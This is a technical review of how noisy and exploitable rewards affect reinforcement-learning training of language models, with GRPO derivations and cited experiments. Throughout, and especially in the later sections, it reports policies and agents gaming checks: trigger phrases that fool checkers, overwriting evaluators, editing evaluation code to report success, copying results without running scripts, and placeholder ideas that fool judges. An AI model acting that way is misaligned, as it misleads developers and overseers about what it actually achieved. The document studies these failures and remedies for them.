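Developers can check software tasks for random errors by running a known correct solution several times. Li, Wang and colleagues did this in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) before training an agent to fix bugs. Their method returns to an earlier step in an attempt, tries a different action and compares the final test results, so unstable tests would make the comparison meaningless.

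They ran each task's known solution three times, with different seeds and test orders, and kept the task only if all three runs gave identical results. This removed 166 tasks (6.8%) from the SWE-Gym collection and 9.4% of tasks from the SWE-rebench collection, leaving 3,472 tasks for training. Most of the discarded SWE-Gym tasks had tests that depended on the order of unordered items, on randomised internal codes or on the computer's time zone. They also fixed the version of every software package and replayed saved copies of web responses, which removes some causes of instability without discarding tasks.

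Three runs catch very unstable tasks but miss many mildly unstable ones. If a correct solution fails with probability f on each run, the chance of three identical results is

(1 − f)³ + f³

A task that fails half the time has a 25% chance of passing the filter, but one that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance. The errors that remain are therefore mostly rare ones. The filter also uses only correct solutions, so it can't detect a test that sometimes passes a wrong program.

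### Why random errors scale the training signal by J

To see why the Youden index J determines how fast a policy learns, let a be the false-positive rate, b the false-negative rate (so J = 1 − a − b) and g the share of good outputs in a group. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a good output gets 1 − b on average and a bad one gets a. The group's average reward is

g(1 − b) + (1 − g)a = a + Jg

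GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, which leaves

good output: (1 − b) − (a + Jg) = J(1 − g)

bad output: a − (a + Jg) = −Jg

With perfect labels, these would be 1 − g and −g. Random errors therefore multiply the average signal by J, so the sign of J sets the direction of learning. If J is 0.5, the policy learns at half the speed.

This derivation assumes that rewards are pass or fail, that the groups are large, and that the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is good. It also leaves out GRPO's last step, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Errors change the standard deviation too, so the slowdown also depends on which kind of error is more common.

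If one output in ten is good and J is 0.3, the signal in a large group is 53% of its error-free strength when all the errors are false negatives, but only 20% when they are all false positives. If nine outputs in ten are good, the two figures swap. False positives therefore weaken the signal more than false negatives do when good outputs are rare, as they are in research. In groups of eight, with one output in ten good, the gap is much smaller: 33% with false negatives and 26% with false positives. This is because false negatives leave about 78% of these groups with no passes, and those groups provide no signal.

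### What happened when researchers added errors on purpose

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on code. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, in groups of eight, and randomly changed some of the test results. These are the percentages of 594 other problems that the policy solved on its first attempt, averaged over five training runs:

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved |
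|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The results fit the theory well. Training helped whenever J was clearly positive, had almost no effect when J was zero and ruined the policy when J was −0.1. With J at 0.3, the gain was 40% of the error-free gain when all the errors were false negatives and 23% when they were all false positives. These figures are fairly close to the 33% and 26% calculated above.

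Rad and colleagues also predict that a policy trained with noisy rewards will eventually catch up, provided J is positive. Their runs lasted only two passes through the data, too short to confirm this. Even in theory, the prediction fails if training includes a KL penalty, a common term that keeps the policy close to its starting point. The penalty balances the weakened signal before the policy has finished improving, so random errors both slow training and lower the final score. A policy that never produces a good output can't catch up either, because training has nothing to reinforce.

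#### Reversing the rewards for whole questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reported that training on mathematics problems can tolerate many reward errors. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 problems, each with a 40% chance of having the rewards for all its answers reversed, which makes J only 0.2. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Training failed when the chance of reversal was 50%, at which point the rewards carried no information.

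In another experiment in the same study, the same model reached 70.2% when the reward only counted phrases such as "First, I need to" and ignored the answer, although its accuracy fell later in training. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on knowing which answers were right. Lv and colleagues conclude that training mainly brought out reasoning abilities that the model already had.

Prior exposure to the benchmark may be part of the explanation. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%, so the Qwen model had probably seen many of them before.

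Llama-3.1-8B was also much less tolerant of errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, it collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards. J was then 0.4, so the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weaker reasoning. A positive J guarantees only that the average update goes in the right direction, and a model that rarely succeeds may have too few useful examples for the errors to average out.

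#### Reversing the rewards for single outputs

Lv and colleagues reversed whole questions because they expected errors in single outputs to do little harm. Plesner and colleagues found the opposite in code. They reused the short Python problems from their experiment with judges, and reversed 10% of the test results in four different ways. These are the best scores for two models:

| What they reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
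|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a problem | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single test results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors shared by the whole group lowered scores by at most 1.4 points, while errors in single programs or single results lowered them by 3.0 to 4.6. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two training runs, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. With whole problems reversed, Qwen3 8B's average score late in training stayed within a point of the error-free result at rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. At 20%, the uncertainty is larger than the effect, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

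The way GRPO computes advantages may explain why single errors do more damage. Reversing all the labels in a group reverses every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average signal is (1 − 2p) times the original, and this factor is again J. A group in which every program is correct gives no signal even when reversed, because its rewards are still equal.

A single error can create a false contrast in such a group. If all eight programs are correct and the tests wrongly fail one, that program gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get 0.38 each. With a 10% error rate, 57% of all-correct groups would contain at least one error. The false contrasts cancel out on average, but they make each update less reliable and become more common as the policy improves.

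Experiments on research ideas usually have this more harmful kind of error, which is independent between runs, because every run has its own seed. A misprinted answer or a badly written test instead affects the whole group. Real errors are often partly shared within a group. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of mathematics checkers in which the correlation between errors in the same group of eight was 0.53, although some of this correlation may only reflect that certain questions were harder to check.

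#### Wrong answers that stay in the dataset

Plesner and colleagues and Rad and colleagues drew new random errors during training, but a wrong answer in a dataset stays the same each time the question comes up. The policy is therefore rewarded for one particular mistake and never for the correct answer. The investment firm Bridgewater trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers that were all wrong, and the model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 9% lower than with correct answers. It was also lower than when only the format of the answer was rewarded.

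An earlier version of that dataset made wrong labels look less harmful, because 16% of its supposedly wrong answers were right. Anyone who adds wrong labels to test a training method should therefore check that those labels are wrong.

### Reward models trained on noisy labels

All of these experiments, except one run on answer phrases, gave noisy rewards directly to a policy. A reward model learns from all its labels before it scores anything, so it can average out errors across similar examples.

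Suppose a share p of ideas of a certain kind would succeed. With random errors, the share labelled as successes is a + Jp, and a reward model trained on enough pass/fail labels will learn to predict that number. If a is 0.1 and J is 0.6, the model will score ideas that succeed 80% of the time at 0.58 and ideas that succeed 20% of the time at 0.22, which ranks them correctly but misstates their probability of success.

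This calibration error is harmless in GRPO, because it changes every score in the same way, but it can mislead an agent that uses the scores to decide which runs to skip.

Random errors also make each label less informative, which matters when data is limited. When outcomes are hard to predict and the two error rates are equal, a noisy label carries roughly J² times as much information as a correct one. With 10% of labels wrong, J is 0.8, so a developer needs about 1.6 times as many labels as with error-free labels. With 36% wrong, as in the example with one run per idea, the developer needs about 13 times as many.

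None of the studies described here tested the effect of random label error directly, by reversing some of a reward model's training labels at random and then using the model to train a policy. The nearest evidence is an experiment by Lv and colleagues on open-ended requests for help. They stopped the training of a reward model at different points to get versions that were 65%, 75% and 85% accurate, and trained a policy with each. GPT-4o then compared the policies' answers to 200 questions. The policy trained with the 85% version beat the one trained with the 75% version by only 4 percentage points, but beat the one trained with the 65% version by 25.

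This suggests that a reward model can be moderately inaccurate without doing much harm. The result doesn't isolate the effect of label errors, because a reward model whose training is stopped early makes most of its mistakes on difficult cases, not at random. The 65% version also gave most answers similar scores, with a variance of 0.067 compared with 0.194 for the best version, and that alone could have weakened the training signal.

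Zhu and colleagues' comparison of carefully checked tests with machine-written ones is similarly confounded, because the two sets of tests came with different programming problems. Label errors may therefore explain only part of the difference between the resulting policies.

### What each remedy costs

Repeating runs is the most direct remedy and usually the most expensive. Developers can also keep the single runs but use only pairs with a large measured gap. The table compares the two for the earlier example, with a true difference of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0:

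| Method | Runs per usable label | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| One run per idea | 2 | 64% |
| One run per idea, keeping only gaps of at least 1.5 | 6.3 | 75% |
| Four runs per idea | 8 | 76% |
| Eight runs per idea | 16 | 84% |

The wider margin takes more runs per label than it seems to, because it discards 68% of the pairs. It still takes slightly fewer than running each idea four times, for about the same accuracy. However, when the true differences between ideas vary in size, it keeps mostly the easy pairs, so the reward model gets less training in telling similar ideas apart.

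For training a reward model, it can be better to run each idea only once. Sixteen runs can label one pair with eight runs per idea, which is worth about 0.47 of a correct label by the J² rule. The same 16 runs could label eight pairs with one run per idea, which is worth about 0.61 of a correct label in total and covers many more ideas. This assumes that new ideas take little work to write and implement. Repeats are more useful for test pairs, where label errors make it harder to measure how good the reward model is, and for choosing an idea to build on.

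Repeating the baseline run also helps, because every new idea is compared with it. If a developer averages many baseline runs, a single run of an idea that is truly 0.5 points better will beat that average 69% of the time, compared with 64% against a single baseline run. The extra runs add little compute per idea when many ideas share the baseline. If the developer uses only one baseline run and it scores low by chance, every idea will look better than it is.

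Filtering out unstable tasks takes little compute when a correct solution already exists. The three-run check requires three test runs per task, and the developer can then use the task any number of times. New research ideas have no known correct result to check against, so the closest equivalent is to rerun the baseline and drop tasks where its score varies too much.

#### Correcting the loss

A noise-corrected loss needs no extra runs, but the developer has to know the error rates. The simplest version changes the reward to

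corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / J

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.3, the correction changes the reward for a pass to 1.5 and the reward for a fail to −0.17. Correct programs then get 1 on average and incorrect ones get 0, as they would with perfect labels. The correction also makes the reward more variable, especially when J is small. In GRPO, developers have to apply the correction after the algorithm computes the advantages. If they apply it earlier, it has no effect, because GRPO removes any constant that is added to every reward or that multiplies every reward.

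For a reward model with a pass/fail loss, the equivalent is to replace its prediction p with a + Jp when computing the loss. The model can then learn the true probability from noisy labels.

Estimating the error rates requires some trusted labels. With 100 outputs known to be bad, an estimated false-positive rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Gupta and Joshi review one method that needs only the false-negative rate, which it estimates during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of rejected answers. In a test where a mathematics checker rejected correct answers because of their format, the method raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2.

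Correcting for the ordinary errors of real checkers gave smaller gains, of 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule. Another method gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics by correcting for the errors of reward models. Correction didn't help when the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates, because those errors depend on the question. No one has tested either method against errors that the policy can learn to trigger.

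## Wrong passes that training learns to exploit

A false positive that the policy can trigger does more harm than an equally common random one, because training makes it more common. Suppose two checks pass every good program and 5% of bad ones. The first passes those bad programs at random. The second passes any program with a certain feature, which 5% of bad programs happen to have. If one program in ten is good, the average reward under either check is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145.

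With the first check, every kind of bad program earns 0.05 on average. This is below 0.145, so training makes bad programs less likely. With the second, a bad program that has the feature earns 1, the same as a good program, so training makes such programs more likely. If adding the feature is easier than solving the task, most programs will eventually have it. J starts at 0.95 for both checks. It stays there for the first but falls towards 0 for the second as the policy learns to add the feature.

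### Which exploits do the most damage

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built errors into a perfect checker for arithmetic problems and trained two models on its rewards with a variant of GRPO. These are the percentages of answers to new problems that were correct:

| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
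| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer with a certain polite opening | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer with a certain programming term | 0.6 | 2.0 |

With each of the last two errors, a single word is enough for an answer to pass, but the policies responded differently. Policies trained with the polite-opening error added the word and then mostly solved the problem properly. Soon nearly every answer earned full reward, which left nothing to learn from, so accuracy stalled. Policies trained with the programming-term error wrote code-like text and made up its output, and their accuracy collapsed.

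Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how good the outputs with the trigger really are:

C = average true advantage of the outputs that contain the trigger

The true advantage is what GRPO would compute with perfect rewards. In a group of four with one correct answer, a trigger that appears in the correct answer (1.73) and one wrong answer (−0.58) has a C of 0.58, while one that appears in two wrong answers has a C of −0.58. They tried about 60 short phrases as triggers, and the outcome usually depended on C and on how common the phrase was before training:

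| | Positive C | Negative C |
|---|---|---|
| Common at the start | Accuracy stalls | Accuracy collapses |
| Rarer at the start | Often spreads, and accuracy stalls | Usually fades and does little harm |

The checker's initial error rate is a poor predictor of how much harm it does. A version that passed near misses on only one side of the right number accepted fewer wrong answers than one that passed them on both sides, but it did more harm, probably because it taught the policy to aim too high or too low. The reliability of an exploit also matters, since the policies stopped exploiting the programming term when it got an answer passed automatically only half the time.

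Policies also learn to avoid false negatives, which is usually much less harmful. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

### Test suites that pass wrong programs

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured wrong passes in real test suites. For each of 49 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, language models tried to write a patch that passed the tests without fixing the bug. A patch counted only if it also behaved differently from the known correct fix on extra inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%.

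These figures come from a determined attacker, and many of the differences were on inputs that the bug report didn't mention. On inputs that it did mention, the rates were 8.2% and 21.8%. Agents that aren't told to cheat produce fewer wrong passes. Rajan checked 873 patches from a coding agent's training set, all of which had passed their tests but differed from the known fix. Language-model reviewers judged between 6.4% and 10.5% of them to be wrong, depending on how strictly the reviews had to agree, but no person checked these verdicts. One of the wrong patches checked for the random seeds used in the test and returned stored answers.

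Adding model-written tests can replace false positives with false negatives. In Rajan's experiment, 61.9% of the repair tests a model wrote failed on the correct fix, so a policy trained on them would lose reward for correct fixes.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) directly tested whether wrong passes damage training. Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 MBPP problems, using either the original tests, about three per problem, or a replacement set of about 105 per problem, with five training runs for each. Policies trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than those trained with the larger set. On held-out problems marked with the larger test set, they scored only 0.20 points lower, and a gap of more than 0.75 points is unlikely.

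The weak tests therefore made training look more successful than it was, but did little measurable harm. The share of wrong passes didn't grow. It also stayed flat in an 800-step follow-up with two other small models, although one model's result was too noisy to rule out a modest rise.

The likely reason is that there was no general trick to learn. Each weak test let through specific mistakes on one problem, and the untrained models were already making most of those mistakes. On the problem with the most persistent wrong passes, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. When a group contained both a correct program and a wrong one that passed, both got the same reward, so the reward did not favor the wrong one.

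Some apparent errors also came from faults in the larger test set. Of 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the new ones, about 48% were confirmed to be wrong. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable policy might find exploits that they couldn't.

### Experiments with inflated results

Machine-learning experiments give a policy more ways to score well without a good idea, because the policy often controls how the data is handled and the baseline is run. In *BaitBench*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in three artificial prediction tasks. Each shortcut raised the score on a public test set but was useless on a hidden one.

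In one task, every row of data belonged to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the value to predict was

target = part predictable from the features + fixed offset for the entity + noise

In another form of leakage, the same entities appeared in the training data and the public test set, so an agent could average an entity's past values instead of learning to predict. The hidden set contained only new entities, for which the agent had no past values to average.

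In another task, coin flips decided the labels, so no method could beat 50% accuracy except by luck. The smallest version had 20 public test rows. Random guessing gets at least 15 of 20 right about 2% of the time, so an agent that tries 100 sets of guesses has an 88% chance of reaching 75% accuracy.

Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents couldn't change the evaluator, but AI judges found that 57.1% of runs exploited a shortcut. On the two tasks with numerical targets, the median exploiting run had an error 1.005 higher on hidden data than on public data, compared with a gap of 0.012 for the other runs.

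Some of this may not have been cheating, since the agents had been told to improve the public score and half of the prompts gave no warning about leakage. But an execution label doesn't depend on the agent's intent. A label based on the public score would have counted many of these runs as successes, and training on such labels would reward the policy for using the shortcut.

A weak baseline has the same effect. In the earlier example, the baseline averaged 48.0% and a new idea had to beat it by 2.27 points. If an agent measures the baseline with a poor learning rate and gets 45.0%, an idea that averages 47.5% will count as a success, although it is worse than the properly tuned baseline. Developers can prevent this by measuring the baseline themselves and keeping its score fixed.

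Agents can also interfere with the scoring. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from published agent logs. Some agents changed the evaluation code to report success, and others copied figures from a text file instead of running the scripts that should have produced them. A pass/fail score would have hidden both. Scoring faults can also lower an agent's score, as when a bug in one benchmark caused testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

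### Can a policy game an execution reward?

When executed results supply the reward, the reward is a number from a test suite or a scoring script, and a policy may be able to raise that number without doing the task. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* nevertheless calls reality "the unique reward function that cannot be gamed". Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey with a similar view, that verifiable rewards effectively eliminate the problem because a policy can't trick a compiler. This view is partly right, because persuasive writing doesn't change what a program does when it runs.

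Gupta and Joshi describe a coding study in which the policy could overwrite its own evaluator. One model learned to do so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. In another study where the policy could overwrite the tests, only two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. Even a formal proof checker confirms only that a proof fits the formal statement, so if someone has translated the problem wrongly, a valid proof may prove something else.

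The claim that execution can't be gamed is therefore not true in general. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* itself warns that an agent could attack the sandbox or environment it is measured in.

### Policies that learn to fool a judge

Judges that look accurate on a fixed set of answers can still fail as a reward. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a fine-tuned judge did well on fixed mathematics answers, but after about 450 training iterations, its rewards diverged from those of a stronger reference model. The policy's accuracy then fell and training collapsed. A rule-based answer checker did not have this problem. Gupta and Joshi report other collapses, including one in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the same empty phrase.

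Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. For each pattern that might fool a judge, they calculated its *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded outputs per training step:

exposure = outputs per step × share with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 outputs per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of outputs and that the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. One that appears in 0.5% of outputs and that the judge wrongly accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of 1.2, so the policy should learn to exploit the first pattern sooner. In the main experiments, on mathematics problems, the policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

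Exploitation happened only on hard problems. An accepted answer gets an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one the judge accepts in a group of eight, but only 0.58 if the judge accepts six. Research ideas may therefore be especially vulnerable, because good ones are rare. However, Lyu, Zhao and Qin had first fine-tuned the policies to produce the patterns. Policies without that fine-tuning hardly ever produced them, and showed no exploitation within 300 steps.

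A policy can also fool a judge with ordinary mistakes. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school mathematics problems with judges that couldn't see the correct answers. The table shows percentages for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on 200 held-out problems, before training and after 150 steps:

| Source of the reward | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepts |
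|---|---|---|
| 1.5-billion-parameter judge | 61 → 43 | 78 → 99 |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 61 → 59 | 69 → 90 |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 61 → 61 | 66 → 78 |
| Known correct answers | 61 → 65 | – |

The answers that fooled the judges were usually fluent solutions with an error. In one, every step was correct except the final sum. Training on known answers raised this policy's accuracy, so the judges were the reason it hadn't improved. A smaller policy showed no clear gain even with known answers.

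Wang also asked whether exploitation depends on the judge's accuracy or on how far its ability exceeds the policy's. Across 12 pairs of policy and judge, policies fooled the more accurate judges less often by the end of training (a correlation of −0.69). In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead in ability over its policy was fooled 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if a larger lead protected the judge. Twelve pairs are too few to settle the question.

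*Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to generate research ideas and rewarded it when a judge decided that its idea matched the one in a real paper. The judge's input included the research question and the paper's abstract. The policy learned to write placeholder text in place of the idea. While reasoning about the answer, the judge filled in the missing idea, judged that it matched the abstract and gave full reward.

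Salimi and colleagues replaced the single judge with several models that debate before deciding. On 177 examples labelled by experts, the share of rewarded ideas that deserved the reward rose from 85% to 100%. This is an improvement, but they had used the same examples to compare versions of the judge, and a policy trained against the new judge could find other weaknesses.

Rubrics don't solve the problem either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak judge with a stronger one that agreed with a reference panel 92% of the time. Gupta and Joshi report that under the weak judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that the answer didn't actually meet rose from 39% to 65%, with no such trend under the strong one. Judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of prompts, which suggests that the rubric left out something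 important.

### How the two kinds of exploit differ

A weak test usually affects one task, while a weakness in a judge can affect every task it scores. The main exception for execution is evaluation code shared across tasks, which a policy can exploit on all of them once it can change the code.

Developers can often expose a wrong pass by running the code on new inputs or scoring the experiment on new data. Crude attacks on judges, such as empty answers, are easy to see in the outputs. A fluent but wrong research idea is much harder to detect, because the only reliable check may be to run the experiment that the judge was supposed to replace.

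Tests are also easier to repair. A developer can run a new test on a known solution and on the program that should fail, and keep the test only if the solution passes and the other program fails. Rajan used these two checks to produce working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes. Repairs are unreliable without both checks. When an AI judge assessed whether new tests blocked an exploit, 16 of the 42 approvals that could be checked were wrong, even though the correct fix had already passed every test.

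Judges can also improve, but it is harder to know when the work is finished. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that researchers retrained on known attacks. This cut its average false positives during training from 655 to 42, but newly found attacks still succeeded 9% to 31% of the time. When Lyu, Zhao and Qin blocked one pattern with a fixed rule, the policy exploited a different one in all four runs. Some gaps are easier to close. For example, a syntax check would have caught the invalid code that the judge approved.

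These advantages of execution disappear when a research idea is too expensive to run.

### Which remedies work

Hidden tests and held-out data are the best-supported remedies for wrong passes in code and experiments. In BaitBench, the hidden data clearly exposed the shortcuts. But a policy rewarded thousands of times for its score on hidden data can slowly fit that data too. A separate set used only for the final evaluation would reveal this.

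Developers can also find weak tests before training. Zhang took 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts predicted where wrong passes would occur during training, with a correlation of 0.80. Repairing the worst 18 of the 250 test suites would have removed about half of the wrong passes.

Protecting the evaluator is necessary but doesn't stop leakage, as BaitBench showed. Warning the agents about shortcuts only reduced exploitation from 60.2% of runs to 54.0%. In another benchmark that Gupta and Joshi describe, stricter protection of the graders cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing success on the tasks.

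#### Reviewing logs with a second model

A second model can look for exploits that a score would miss. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) built known biases into judges. Gupta and Joshi report that an auditing agent later identified all six runs in which a policy had exploited those biases. In BaitBench, two AI reviewers agreed on 93.6% of runs, but their task was easier because they could see the hidden scores.

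Reviewers are worse at spotting a capable policy's mistakes. Zhang had two strong models read programs by small models without running them, and their scores separated wrong passes from correct programs with an AUC between 0.89 and 0.96. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro reviewed their own programs, the AUC was 0.62 and 0.64. They did no better on each other's programs, so stronger models' errors may be harder to spot. A review is also less trustworthy when its verdict is part of the reward, because the policy can learn to write logs that look clean.

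#### Using a trusted check part of the time

Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten was mostly enough to keep accuracy from stalling, but preventing collapse required using it on half the steps. The policy usually kept using the trigger but also learned to solve the problem.

#### Retraining the reward model on new runs

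A policy can also exploit a reward model trained on past results by moving towards outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* tested whether regular retraining prevents this. It used GRPO to train four copies of a small coding model on MBPP problems. Three copies each got their rewards from a separate simple reward model, and these reward models were identical at the start. One reward model stayed frozen. The other two were retrained every 25 steps on 10% of their policy's recent programs, one with test results as labels and the other with an AI judge's labels. The fourth copy received the test results directly as rewards.

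| Source of the reward | Average reward at the end | Real test score at the end | Best real test score in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Retrained on judge labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Retrained on test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Test results directly | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

The frozen reward model gave the highest rewards to the worst policy, which ended up writing very short, useless programs. Retraining the reward model on judge labels prevented much of the damage, and retraining it on test results prevented more. The two retrained models had the same design, schedule and number of labels, so this is a direct comparison of execution and judge labels, though only for code.

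Each method had only one training run, and the reward model was easy to exploit because it used only simple features of the code. The policy trained directly on test results had no reward model to exploit, yet it also fell, from 0.687 to 0.460. Something other than exploiting the reward model must therefore explain at least part of the decline in all four policies.

The reward model's error on newly run programs was almost unrelated to whether exploitation was getting worse (a correlation of 0.06), so it did not work as a warning sign, as the researchers had hoped. Retraining on a fixed schedule is safer until there is a better sign. For the nanoGPT ideas, running 10% of a round of 128 would take about 43 GPU-hours instead of about 430 for the full round. Retraining also depends on the quality of the runs, because if the policy has learned to exploit the tests themselves, the new labels will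 train the reward model to approve the exploit.
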